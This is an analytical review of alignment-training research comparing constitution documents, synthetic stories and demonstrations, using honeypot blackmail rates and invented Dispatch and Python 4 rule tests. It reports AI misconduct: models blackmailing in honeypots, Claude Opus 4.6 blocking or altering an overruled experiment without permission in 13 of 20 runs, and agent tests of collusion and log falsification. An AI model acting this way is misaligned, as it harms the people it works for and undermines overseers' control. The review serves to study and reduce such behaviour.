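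They therefore tried to change those expectations with new fiction. They gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about an AI that lives up to it. The stories were not aimed at blackmail or anything else in the honeypots. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by a short round of general chat training, reduced misconduct significantly compared with chat training alone.

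A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters with what the researchers call good mental health, who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

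Training on a corpus of over 300 million tokens that combined many kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from more than 60 percent to 25 percent. The best mixture reported, which emphasized positive stories, reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. Misconduct was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. These rates were measured before any reinforcement learning, and the advantage lasted through a later round of it.

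This comparison comes closest to testing whether rule text adds anything to other training, but the corpus was not pure rule text. The stories narrate an AI's decisions and its reasons for them, so they are close to third-person demonstrations with reasoning. The instructions for writing the other documents also allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations. The reduction from 65 to 19 percent could be due as much to these examples as to any statement of the constitution.

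The control arm was also weak, because it skipped the document stage and got no other text in its place. Fiction about AIs that neither follow nor break the constitution would have been a good filler, since it could match the stories in both subject and length.

### Two results of 19 percent

Two almost unrelated results in this research have the same rate, 19 percent. It was the rate after training on advice without the rewriting step, which was nearly a complete failure, and also after training on the best mixture of documents and stories, which was a large success.

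| | Near-copies and advice | Documents and stories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Sonnet 4, already an assistant | A base model, with general chat training afterwards |
| Evaluation | Average of three honeypots | Blackmail |
| Size of training data | 3 to 85 million tokens | Up to about 350 million tokens |
| Misconduct in the control | 22% | 65% |
| Lowest misconduct | About 1% | 19% |

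The last row doesn't show that reasoned demonstrations work better than documents, because the two methods started from different models. Training on the advice started from a model that had already been through Anthropic's safety training and misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on the documents had to start from a model with hardly any safety training.

Measuring the change in log-odds, as Meinke and Evans did, removes some of the effect of the starting rate. On this measure, the fall from 22 to 3 percent for the near-copies is 2.2 nats, and the fall from 65 to 19 percent for the documents is 2.1 nats. These nearly equal shifts are no more informative than the raw percentages, because the documents used about ten times as many tokens, and nobody has shown that lowering the log-odds of blackmail by one nat is as hard as lowering those of the three-test average by the same amount.

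A fair comparison would train copies of one base model on the documents, the advice, both or neither. Every copy would get the same general chat training and the same three honeypot evaluations, and those not given the documents would train on general text instead. This design would directly test Kutasov and colleagues' belief that combining documents and demonstrations works best.

### Recall and conduct

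Kutasov and colleagues checked whether models that could recall the constitution also behaved better. They compared many experimental models trained on different document mixtures and then on a small amount of general chat data. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also did better on open-ended questions and blackmailed less. The researchers call the correlation high but give no coefficient, and conclude that the models are "somewhat internalizing the content".

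The models were also trained on different amounts of text, up to hundreds of millions of tokens. More text could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail, so the two could be correlated even if better recall does not itself reduce blackmail. The smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones, although the researchers expect this to matter little. Comparing models trained on equal amounts of text would be more convincing, because if those with better recall still behaved better, the amount of text could not be the reason.

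There is other evidence that models can recall what they were taught better than they act on it. Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could name more of the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between the answers their models gave when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained after training on high-quality replies, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. A good recall score can confirm that a model has learned the documents, but developers still have to test its behaviour to find out whether it acts on them.

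### What in the documents does the work

A corpus about an AI constitution contains statements of principle, examples of good conduct, and much general discussion of AI safety, any of which might reduce blackmail. An experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that the general discussion has this effect. The experiment used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the good action, another on the same number in which AIs choose the bad one, and the third on neither set. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

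On seven tests in chat form, both document-trained models did at least as well as the model without documents. They differed clearly on only two. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad examples did better on difficult moral trade-offs. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped mainly by making AI alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

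Some of the fall from 65 to 19 percent might therefore have happened with documents that contain little about the constitution or contradict it. Probably not all of it would have, since blackmail was the test on which good examples did better than bad ones. OpenAI's documents also covered a narrower range than Anthropic's. They were fictional scenarios and news reports about single decisions, and none of them explained a constitution.

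Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) studied constitution documents more directly in *Constitutional midtraining*. According to its subtitle, "Content presence drives alignment gains", the benefit comes from having the content in the training data at all. Baines and colleagues summarize the paper's results as positive in several settings, but weaker when a model has to resist active pressure or when the documents conflict with later fine-tuning. In their own dispatch experiment, replacing some worked examples with plain descriptions of the rules also made the documents less effective. If that holds for constitutions, a good part of the documents' effect depends on their examples.

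The honeypots are also least informative about behavior under pressure, because each one tests a few fixed temptations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios they haven't tested, and that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models on Anthropic's own training systems. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

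Later tests support the first of these worries. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a research job in which a colleague had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the result shows that recent Claude models' near-perfect scores on blackmail tests don't extend to every conflict with the people in charge.

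For Larkfield, a test under pressure would need more than one request. The customer with the kettle could ask for the Mastercard refund, then say the gift card is lost, and then claim another employee already agreed. A model that learned clause 3 only as a fact about the shop may get the first reply right but agree to the refund by the third.

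## Tests on rules that were described but never demonstrated

Anthropic hoped that documents about the constitution would guide Claude in situations its demonstrations didn't cover. Honeypots can't test this cleanly, because when Claude refuses to blackmail someone, nobody can tell which principle the refusal comes from or whether an earlier training example already covered the situation. A policy made of separate clauses can be tested more directly. The experimenter puts every clause in the rule text, leaves some out of the demonstrations, and checks whether the model also follows the clauses that were left out.

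Held-out rules are the clearest test of rule text because a model can't learn them from the demonstrations. If training on 8,000 sample refunds gets a model to follow clause 3 almost perfectly, adding the text of clause 3 can hardly raise its score, however much the model learns from the text. But if no sample refund involves a customer with three recent refunds, a model trained only on the samples has no examples of sending such a customer to a human colleague, as clause 7 requires. If a second model trained on the same samples plus the policy does so, the text is the likely cause.

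### New cases, new rules and new combinations

A request to Larkfield's assistant can differ from its demonstrations in three ways:

- **A new case under a demonstrated rule.** The demonstrations apply clause 3 to kettles and lamps, and the test customer returns a toaster.
- **A rule that no demonstration depends on.** A customer with three refunds in the past 90 days asks for a fourth, and the demonstrations never showed what to do.
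- **A new combination of rules.** The demonstrations include clearance items and faulty items, but no faulty clearance item. Clause 4 would allow only an exchange, and clause 5 overrides it.

Held-out rules and new combinations are easy to confuse because a held-out rule may only matter once the model has applied several others. Suppose the customer with three recent refunds returns a faulty lamp after 200 days. The model has to use clause 5 to determine that a refund is possible, and then clause 7 to determine who handles it. If it turns the customer away, it may have failed to learn clause 5 rather than clause 7.

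### The dispatch charter

Baines and colleagues tested held-out rules in their dispatch experiment, whose setting they call Dispatch. The charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a run. The first three say which crews qualify:

1. The crew's skill is at least the run's difficulty.
2. The crew has completed fewer than three runs this week. *(held out)*
3. The crew has the specialty that the run requires, if any.

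The other four rank the qualified crews, each applying only if the ones before it end in a tie:

4. Fewer runs this year.
5. More days since the crew's last run.
6. More deferrals this quarter. *(held out)*
7. Lower registry rank, which is never tied.

The rival policy is to maximize profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost.

One of the demonstrations is a late-night message from a harbour office about run R328. The run needs three sailors for five days, has difficulty 4 and requires a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty, and they are tied on runs this year (7), days since the last run (28) and deferrals (1). Each quote is the sum of a fixed fee, a daily rate for each sailor and a supplement. Kest, for example, charges 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins.

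| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Registry rank | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 8 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 27 | 510 |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 19 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 34 | 890 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 7 | 795 |

Only Kest has the skill for the run, so Kest gets it under the charter. Without the skill clause, the run would go to Ilyan, who has the lowest registry rank. The two held-out clauses have no effect, since no crew has reached three runs this week and all have the same number of deferrals. A model could ignore the columns for weekly runs and deferrals and still get this and the other 8,191 demonstrations right.

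Kest is also the cheapest, so R328 fits both policies. A script can turn R328 into a conflict case by changing only the prices. For example, raising Kest's fixed fee from 40 to 200 would bring its quote to 565 and make Uvara the profit-maximizing choice.

### What the documents added

In the test of held-out clauses, every demonstration was a conflict case in which the reply followed the charter. Before the demonstrations, one copy of each model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, counting repeats, and a control trained on the same amount of general text. The table shows how often each then chose the charter's crew in new conflict cases.

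| | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated clauses, control | 98% | 96% |
| Demonstrated clauses, charter documents | 98% | 98% |
| Held-out clauses, control | 19% | 26% |
| Held-out clauses, charter documents | 53% | 37% |

The demonstrations were enough to teach the five demonstrated clauses, and the documents added almost nothing. On the held-out clauses, the controls did about as well as picking one of five crews at random. The documents raised the score by 34 points for GLM-4.5-Air and 11 for Gemma 3 27B.

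This is good evidence that GLM-4.5-Air learned something from the documents that the demonstrations didn't contain. Baines and colleagues scored 600 decisions for each clause, so random variation in the choice of test cases can explain only a few points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the effect of random variation in training is harder to judge, and it could account for much of the 11 points for Gemma. The smaller Gemma 3 12B, which trained on fewer documents and on demonstrations that fitted both policies, showed no major gain on the held-out clauses.

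Even GLM-4.5-Air got nearly half of these decisions wrong, but a wrong choice doesn't mean the model failed to learn the deferral clause. The clause matters only after ties on clauses 4 and 5, so the model has to carry out two steps it has practised, then apply one it hasn't, and stop before the registry rank. The demonstrations also make this harder, because in thousands of them the model could skip the clause and still decide correctly. *Programming by Backprop* avoided this problem because each held-out function was a complete task, so the worked examples of other functions gave the model no practice in skipping it.

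The wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If the model usually picks the crew that would be correct without the charter's deferral clause, it is probably skipping a step. If its errors are spread over all the crews, it is probably guessing. The published results can't distinguish the two because they sort errors only into the cheapest crew, another crew or an unreadable reply.

Baines and colleagues also tested prompt reminders on a Gemma 3 27B model trained on the charter documents. Telling the model to follow the charter by name made no significant difference to how often it did so, but listing the rules in the prompt made it follow them significantly more often.

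### Removing the worked cases

The rise from 19 to 53 percent isn't the effect of description alone, because some of the worked examples in the charter documents turned on the held-out clauses. One is in a memo about four crews who had all made 14 runs that year and last sailed 18 days earlier:

| Crew | Deferrals this quarter | Registry rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pearltide | 4 | 104 |
| Quartzwind | 3 | 88 |
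| Foxstar | 2 | 12 |
| Harborlight | 1 | 45 |

According to the memo, an operator gave the run to Foxstar because of its registry rank, and a supervisor corrected the record to Pearltide. Except for its format, this account is a demonstration, because it gives the facts of a case, the tempting mistake and the right answer.

Baines and colleagues therefore replaced the documents containing worked cases of the two held-out clauses with the same number of tokens of what they call qualitative description. They kept the worked cases of the other five clauses. The new corpus contained more description of the held-out clauses than the old one, but otherwise the two differed little. Among the experiments on policies, this is the most closely matched comparison of stating a rule and showing it applied, although both versions are documents and neither has the format of the test.

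Both models did worse without the worked cases. How much worse is unclear, because the paper gives the result as an uplift "reduced by a factor of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for gemma27b". The two numbers could be the share of the gain that remained or the share that disappeared:

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with worked cases | 34 points | 11 points |
| Gain left, if the factor is the share that remained | 25 points | 4 points |
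| Gain left, if the factor is the share lost | 9 points | 7 points |

For GLM-4.5-Air, description alone provided most of the benefit on the first reading and about a quarter on the second. Either way, the models kept some of the gain but still got most of the held-out cases wrong. GLM-4.5-Air would have chosen the right crew at most 44 percent of the time.

The difference for Gemma is too small to interpret, because an unexplained gap as large as the entire gain on the held-out clauses also appeared on the five demonstrated clauses. Both corpora still contained the worked examples for those five. Yet after demonstrations that fitted both policies, the Gemma model trained without the held-out clauses' worked cases followed the charter in 64 percent of conflict cases, compared with 75 percent for the model trained with them. This 11-point gap may be due to chance, a side effect of the change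 in documents, or the different batch settings in the second run. For GLM-4.5-Air the corresponding figures were 89 and 90 percent, so its results look steadier.

The documents probably also still contained some application of the held-out clauses. The writing models' instructions forbade working through the procedure to select from a set of crews in a qualitative document, but allowed "short illustration". The qualitative memo about deferrals, for example, compares two named crews. The remaining worked cases may also show a little of how the held-out clauses apply. A document about the registry rank has to show crews tied on every earlier criterion, so it can show a clerk checking the deferrals and finding them equal.

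In a related experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the worked cases for every clause. They then trained the model on demonstrations that fitted both policies and tested it on conflict cases under the demonstrated clauses. With description alone, the model followed the charter 37 percent of the time, against 65 percent with the usual documents and 22 percent for the control, so about a third of the gain remained. Removing worked cases from the documents about profit made hardly any difference, as models chose the cheapest crew 79 percent of the time without them and 81 percent with them, against 69 percent for the control. One possible reason is that "choose the cheapest" is a single step, while the charter is a procedure the model has to learn to carry out. Larkfield's clause 3 is more like the single step, while the way clause 5 overrides three other clauses is more like the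 procedure.

### Python 4

The second setting is an invented programming language. Baines and colleagues wrote about 50 million tokens of documents on "Python 4", a dialect of the real language Python with some deliberately odd rules. Four of them appeared in the demonstrations:

- Every line ends with two semicolons.
- Functions can't return values and have to write their results into a container that the caller supplies.
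- The programmer states how many bytes each new variable needs.
- Lists count from 1, and a slice includes its last element.

Another four were held out:

- The `@` operator multiplies matrices stored as ordinary lists.
- A negative index leaves an element out, so `"abcd"[-3]` gives `"abd"`.
- The words AND, OR and NOT are in capitals.
- Large numbers need underscores, as in `12_000`.

The demonstrations were solutions to programming problems, mixed with a few ordinary chat replies. (One passage in the paper describes a training set that also includes problems with held-out rules, but two others say that those went unused. The results support the second account, because control models picked up the demonstrated rules from the solutions and practically never used a held-out one.)

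The researchers measured whether a model used a rule by writing questions that called for that rule alone. The table shows how often the models used the rules, averaged over each group of four. The "before" figures were measured after general chat training but before any Python 4 demonstrations.

| Model and tokens of Python 4 documents | Demonstrated rules, before | Demonstrated rules, after 1,024 examples | Held-out rules, before | Held-out rules, after 256 examples | Held-out rules, after 1,024 examples |
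|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 22 million | 16% | 83% | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million | 39% | 88% | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million | 76% | 91% | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 40 million | 49% | 92% | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, none | 0% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models had learned many of the held-out rules from the documents, but used them less after learning to write Python 4 programs. Nothing in the demonstrations contradicted those rules. The models may have learned from the solutions that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes. They may also have forgotten some of what the documents taught them, as they might after any further training. Fine-tuning a copy on the same problems in ordinary Python would help distinguish these explanations. The paper describes such a control, but its rule-by-rule results don't include it.

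Baines and colleagues conclude that training on documents and then demonstrations "does not generalize to held-out rules". That seems too strong for the largest model. After 1,024 examples, GLM-4.5-Air with 200 million tokens of documents still used the held-out rules half the time, while its control never did, a gain of 50 percentage points. With 40 million tokens the gain was only 11 points, so more rule text seems to have helped the model keep using the held-out rules after the demonstrations, at least in this one pair of runs.

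### Scoring the rule instead of the task

For Python 4, the researchers also tested the models on programming problems whose reference solutions used a held-out rule, and counted a program as correct if it produced the right output. When they checked the correct programs with pattern-matching rules and a judge model, almost all turned out to be workarounds. For example, a model that had to multiply two matrices would use nested lists and never `@`. Success on these problems had risen with more documents, more demonstrations and larger models, which nearly led the researchers to conclude that the models were applying the held-out rules.

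Task success had measured general skill at writing programs in the dialect, and a refund test can also measure something other than knowledge of the rule. Suppose Larkfield tests clause 7 on customers with three recent refunds and counts a case as correct when the customer ends up with a human colleague. A model that hands over every difficult conversation would score 100 percent without knowing the clause. A model that knows clause 8 would also score 100 percent if the items in the test cost more than $500. A better test uses pairs of simple requests about inexpensive items that differ only in the customer's history, such as three refunds in the past 90 days and two. The model passes only if it hands over the first customer and serves the second.

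A workaround isn't always a violation, though. A programmer who multiplies matrices with loops breaks no rule of Python 4, since the language permits `@` but doesn't require it. Capitalizing AND is closer to an obligation, because the interpreter issues a warning otherwise. Gemma 4 31B's use of `@` falls from 98 to 9 percent, but the model may still know the operator and have picked up a different style from the solutions. Larkfield's clause 3 similarly permits the assistant to send a refund to a gift card already saved on the account. An assistant that never offers this still follows the policy. To find out whether it learned the option, the shop would have to test it with a customer whose original card no longer works.

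An average over several rules can also hide what happened to each. In GLM-4.5-Air trained on 200 million tokens of documents, 1,024 examples reduced the use of capitalized AND and OR from 65 to 22 percent but slightly raised the use of underscores in large numbers, from 57 to 63 percent. jbostock's *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage* reports a similar problem in an earlier pilot of the dispatch experiment. Two Gemma 3 12B models, one trained on charter documents and the other on documents about profit, were then trained for 32 epochs on the same 2,048 demonstrations, which fitted both policies. Both models ended up about 99 percent accurate on new cases of that kind, but that figure did not show how unevenly they followed the charter when the policies conflicted. They followed it 75 to 79 percent of the time in conflict cases that depended on which qualified crew has priority, but only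 32 to 36 percent of the time in those that depended on which crews qualify.

### Exact rules and broad values

Dispatch and Python 4 are both artificial, and their rules have exact answers. The held-out clauses were also the same in every run, and the weekly limit and the deferral count may be harder to apply than the five clauses in the demonstrations. Comparing each model with its control on the same clause accounts for this when measuring the effect of the documents, but difficulty could still explain part of the gap between demonstrated and held-out clauses. Holding out different clauses in different runs would show whether it does.

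Broad values might carry over to new situations more easily than a tie-break, because a model has already learned a great deal about fairness or thrift in pretraining and nothing about deferrals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models with identical demonstrations adopted different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed.

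Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce this with six small and mid-sized open models. One set of documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The demonstrations showed only the liking for cream cheese, and the test measured how much the model favoured affordable things or America in general. If T is the score on that test, with the first sign showing whether the model trained on the documents and the second whether it trained on the demonstrations, the quantity of interest is

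$$I = \left[T(+,+) - T(-,+)\right] - \left[T(+,-) - T(-,-)\right]$$

The first bracket is what the documents add when the model also sees the demonstrations, and the second is what they add on their own. A positive I means the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations. If the documents only made every model slightly more pro-American, by the same amount, the value of I would be zero.

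The twelve results, two for each of six models, ranged from −0.04 to +0.20. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo showed the largest effect for affordability but none for America. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, though they had to reconstruct parts of the method and trained each model only once.

For GLM-4.5-Air on Python 4's held-out rules, with 200 million tokens of documents and 1,024 demonstrations, the formula gives a value for I of about −25 percentage points. The documents added about 74 points without the demonstrations and 50 with them. A developer deciding only whether to add the documents needs just the 50-point figure. But developers train on documents first in the hope that the model will treat the demonstrations as examples of a wider policy, and that requires a positive I. On these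 held-out rules it was clearly negative, even though the demonstrations were correct and consistent with every rule. The same figure can't be calculated for Dispatch because the models' replies before the demonstrations were so often unreadable. In Dispatch, using reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations weakened the documents' effect, as conflicting demonstrations did.

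## Tests after further training

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned a policy. Larkfield might next teach its assistant to book deliveries, and each further round of training changes the same weights that determine how it handles refunds. Hardly anyone has trained one arm on rule text and another on demonstrations, then given both the same later training to see which arm's learned behavior lasts longer. Most published experiments compare a model trained on documents with one that wasn't, so they can show whether the documents' effect lasts but not whether the effect of demonstrations would have lasted longer.

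### Three kinds of later training

Neutral later training uses data unrelated to the policy, such as delivery bookings for the refund assistant. Each step should barely change the loss on a refund case, because gradients from unrelated data are almost perpendicular. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes moving beliefs from a base model trained on synthetic documents into a finished assistant, which worked well enough to suggest that assistant training mostly changes other things. That test used 200,000 examples of instruction data and no reinforcement learning. Small overlaps can still add up over a long run, especially if the new data teaches a habit like agreeing with the customer.

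Later training can also contradict the policy. Larkfield might add chat records from before clause 3 existed, in which staff sent gift-card money to any card the customer named. The experimenter varies the share of these records and measures how large it must be to change the model's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning on other tasks can be neutral or can work against the policy. If the reward is for correct delivery dates, the training has no bearing on refunds. If the reward is for customer satisfaction, the kettle customer gives a better rating when the money goes to the Mastercard, so the reward works against clause 3 even though it isn't defined in terms of that clause. An experimenter should therefore check how often the highest-scoring replies break the policy before calling the training neutral.

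### Why both arms must start equal

An arm that starts with a higher score can stay ahead after later training simply because it had more to lose. Suppose later training pulls every model back towards the score b that it had before learning the policy, and leaves a fraction r of the gain. Then an arm that started at S₀ ends at

$$S = b + r\,(S_0 - b)$$

If r is the same in both arms, the arm that started higher loses more points but still finishes ahead. Judging which kind of data has longer-lasting effects therefore requires comparing r between the arms, rather than the points lost or the final lead.

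The experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh on concern for animals comes closest to a fair test with neutral training, since both arms went through the same unrelated instruction data. But the document arm started that training at 77 percent and the question-and-answer arm at 40. If the baseline b were 30 percent and the retained fraction r were 0.1, the arms would end at about 35 and 31 percent. The documents' lead would nearly disappear even though both arms lost the same share of their gains. So the loss of that lead after 5,000 samples doesn't show that what the model learned from documents is more fragile.

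A reproduction of *Model Spec Midtraining* has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues had reported that documents about a model spec made later fine-tuning more resistant to examples that oppose the spec. Baines and colleagues rebuilt the experiment, using about 10,000 demonstrations with written-out reasoning and replacing a share of the replies with opposite ones. These are the rates of misconduct in a honeypot evaluation for Qwen2.5-32B:

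| Share of opposing replies | Documents, then demonstrations | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents helped at both shares of opposing replies, and their lead shrank only from 38 to 34 points. But the arm with documents moved 25 points towards the opposing replies, while the other arm moved 21. In log-odds, the shifts were 2.0 and 0.9 nats. The documents therefore gave the model a better starting point but did not make it more resistant to the opposing replies. With 20 percent opposing replies, misconduct in the arm with documents reached 67 percent, the same as before any of this training.

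The original result looked more robust because its curve started high. In the figure on opposing examples, the arm with documents started at about 50 percent misconduct with no opposing examples, close to the untrained model's 70 percent, so it had little room to get worse. That starting rate was 5 percent in another figure in the same study, and Baines and colleagues measured 3 percent on the released model.

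An experimenter can equalize the arms by saving several versions of each during training and picking a pair with the same score. The score should be well below 100 percent. Two models that both get 98 percent of refunds right may differ greatly in how close they are to getting them wrong, so comparing the probabilities they give to the correct reply also helps.

### 164 conflicting demonstrations

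The best-known result on contradiction comes from Dispatch, the invented shipping office with a charter for choosing crews. Baines and colleagues first trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents, counting repeats, then on 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations with conflict cases, in which the charter's crew was not the cheapest and the reply went against the documents. The model trained on charter documents then chose the charter's crew in 13 percent of conflict cases, compared with 90 percent without the replacements. For the model trained instead on documents about profit, the share of cheapest crews fell from 92 to 46 percent.

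Comparing these numbers with the control, which was trained only on general text, changes how to interpret them. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that went to the charter's crew, followed by the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The rest were other crews or unreadable replies.

| Documents | Ambiguous demonstrations only | 164 favour the cheapest crew | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
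| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The 164 examples also changed the control's behaviour a lot. The charter-trained model had been 53 points ahead of the control, and its lead shrank to 8 points, so most of the charter documents' effect disappeared. The profit-trained model was 37 points ahead of the control both before and after training on the conflicting examples. Its behaviour changed a lot, but the profit documents still made as much difference as before. Baines and colleagues write that the examples reversed the preference in both directions, yet the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter-trained model did.

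That resistance appeared only in this case. For Gemma 3 27B, the profit documents' lead fell from 37 points to 6, and the charter-trained version ended at 5 percent, below the control's 10. Training on more documents also barely helped. After the conflicting examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 17 percent of the time when it had been trained on a billion tokens of charter material, four points more than with 190 million. Each figure comes from one training run, so the four-point difference could be chance.

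The 164 conflicting examples are stronger evidence than their 2 percent share of the demonstrations suggests. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both policies, so only these 164 show what to do when the policies differ, and they all favour the same policy. A sensible learner would give them a lot of weight. In another run, 10 percent of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This mix also removed most of the documents' benefit.

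The conflicting examples also made the model sensitive to price. The charter's crew usually costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. After ambiguous demonstrations alone, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew when Baines and colleagues raised its price. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model chose that crew much less often as the price rose. An average over all prices therefore depends on which prices the test includes.

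Meanwhile, the model's stated support for the charter hardly changed. The versions trained with and without the conflicting examples scored about the same on a quiz about the clauses and were about equally likely to favour rules over profit in general questions. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

These results don't show that values learned from demonstrations last longer than values learned from documents. The contradicting examples were demonstrations, but no arm trained a model on demonstrations of the charter and then on the same 164 examples. Such a model could abandon the charter's values just as quickly.

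The published models are nearly suitable for such a test. The control reached 77 percent with 164 demonstrations favouring the charter, and somewhat more demonstrations would probably bring it to the 90 percent achieved with the documents. Both arms could then train on identical conflicting examples. A second pair is already equal, since GLM-4.5-Air followed the demonstrated clauses 98 percent of the time after 8,192 charter demonstrations, with or without documents. Training that pair further on examples favouring profit would show whether documents make demonstrated behaviour last longer, though scores this close to the maximum could hide a difference in starting strength.

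### Reinforcement learning on the same task

In Dispatch, Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for choosing the right crew in ambiguous cases, so the reward couldn't distinguish the charter from profit. This training required a model that could already reason, so they used grafting. They trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on documents, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the public assistant version.

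After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the charter graft followed the charter in 40 percent of conflict cases and the control graft in 20 percent. The paper gives the gain as 34 percent, which doesn't match these results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the two were 8 points apart, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason before answering, the charter graft started moderately ahead and lost a little of its lead over 256 training steps.

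The charter graft had trained on 190 million tokens of documents and the control on 50 million tokens of general text. If extra text helps, this difference makes the small gap after reinforcement learning more striking, but nobody knows whether it does. The model had not forgotten the documents entirely. In its reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

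The result was different for Python 4, the invented programming language with some rules left out of the demonstrations. A graft of Gemma 4 31B couldn't solve any programming problems at first, so the researchers trained it on 512 examples before starting reinforcement learning. Its use of the demonstrated rules then rose to over 70 percent, while its use of the held-out rules rose but levelled off at around 20 percent. In the earlier experiment with demonstrations alone, a model of the same size had fallen from 60 to 24 percent on the held-out rules. The graft's rise doesn't show that reinforcement learning protects held-out rules better, because the graft started so low that it could hardly have fallen, and both runs ended at nearly the same level.

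### Anthropic, OpenAI and Tice

Three studies of documents about good AI behaviour seem to disagree about whether the effect survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. General chat training only.
2. Documents about the constitution, then the same general chat training.
3. Documents, then high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour.
4. Documents, then high-quality answers to questions about the model's values.

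Kutasov and colleagues gave all four versions of the model the same reinforcement learning, in situations that reward harmless behaviour, and tested them along the way. The versions trained on documents kept their lead on the honeypots, the questions about the constitution and a light version of the automated alignment assessment. The researchers conclude that the effects of documents and good demonstrations both survive reinforcement learning and combine well with it. This is encouraging, but the reward pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects survive pressure to behave differently. It also had no version trained on high-quality demonstrations without documents, so it can't show whether the effects of the demonstrations would have lasted as well by themselves.

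In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1 percent of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers about AIs that choose the good action in a dangerous situation. On multiple-choice questions about such situations, before chat training, this model picked the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the model trained without those documents. Both models then went through identical chat training and training on pairs of better and worse replies, including many safety examples. Afterward, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9 percent with the documents and 34 percent without them.

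Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models on 728 million more tokens of coding and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed about the same. This is the largest neutral test among these experiments, and it is good evidence that ordinary further training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned from documents, at least in small models that answer multiple-choice questions. The later data included questions in the same format as the test, which may have helped keep the answers stable.

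The documents were still effective when they appeared only in the last 1 percent of base training. After chat training, models trained this way chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models trained on the documents throughout pretraining.

But the same experiment shows that an effect can reverse after further training. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate at which the base model chose the bad action from 45 to 51 percent. After identical later training, that model chose the bad action less often than the one without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct.

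The experiment by OpenAI with good and bad documents used a subset of those from Tice and colleagues. The training that followed, on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, is closer to reinforcement learning on other tasks. The results depend heavily on the test:

- On the multiple-choice questions by Tice and colleagues, the order was as expected, with the model trained on good examples ahead of the control and the one trained on bad examples behind. The gaps were smaller than in the original study.
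- In chat, good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests.
- In tests where the model acts as an agent, the three models were about equal on average.

OpenAI treats this as an early negative result and says that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. The data also allow a more favourable reading. The gap on the multiple-choice questions survived a long round of reinforcement learning, and the model trained on good examples did best on two agent tests, which measure collusion with other AIs and falsifying logs. But that model did worst on a third agent test, so citing only the two successes would be misleading.

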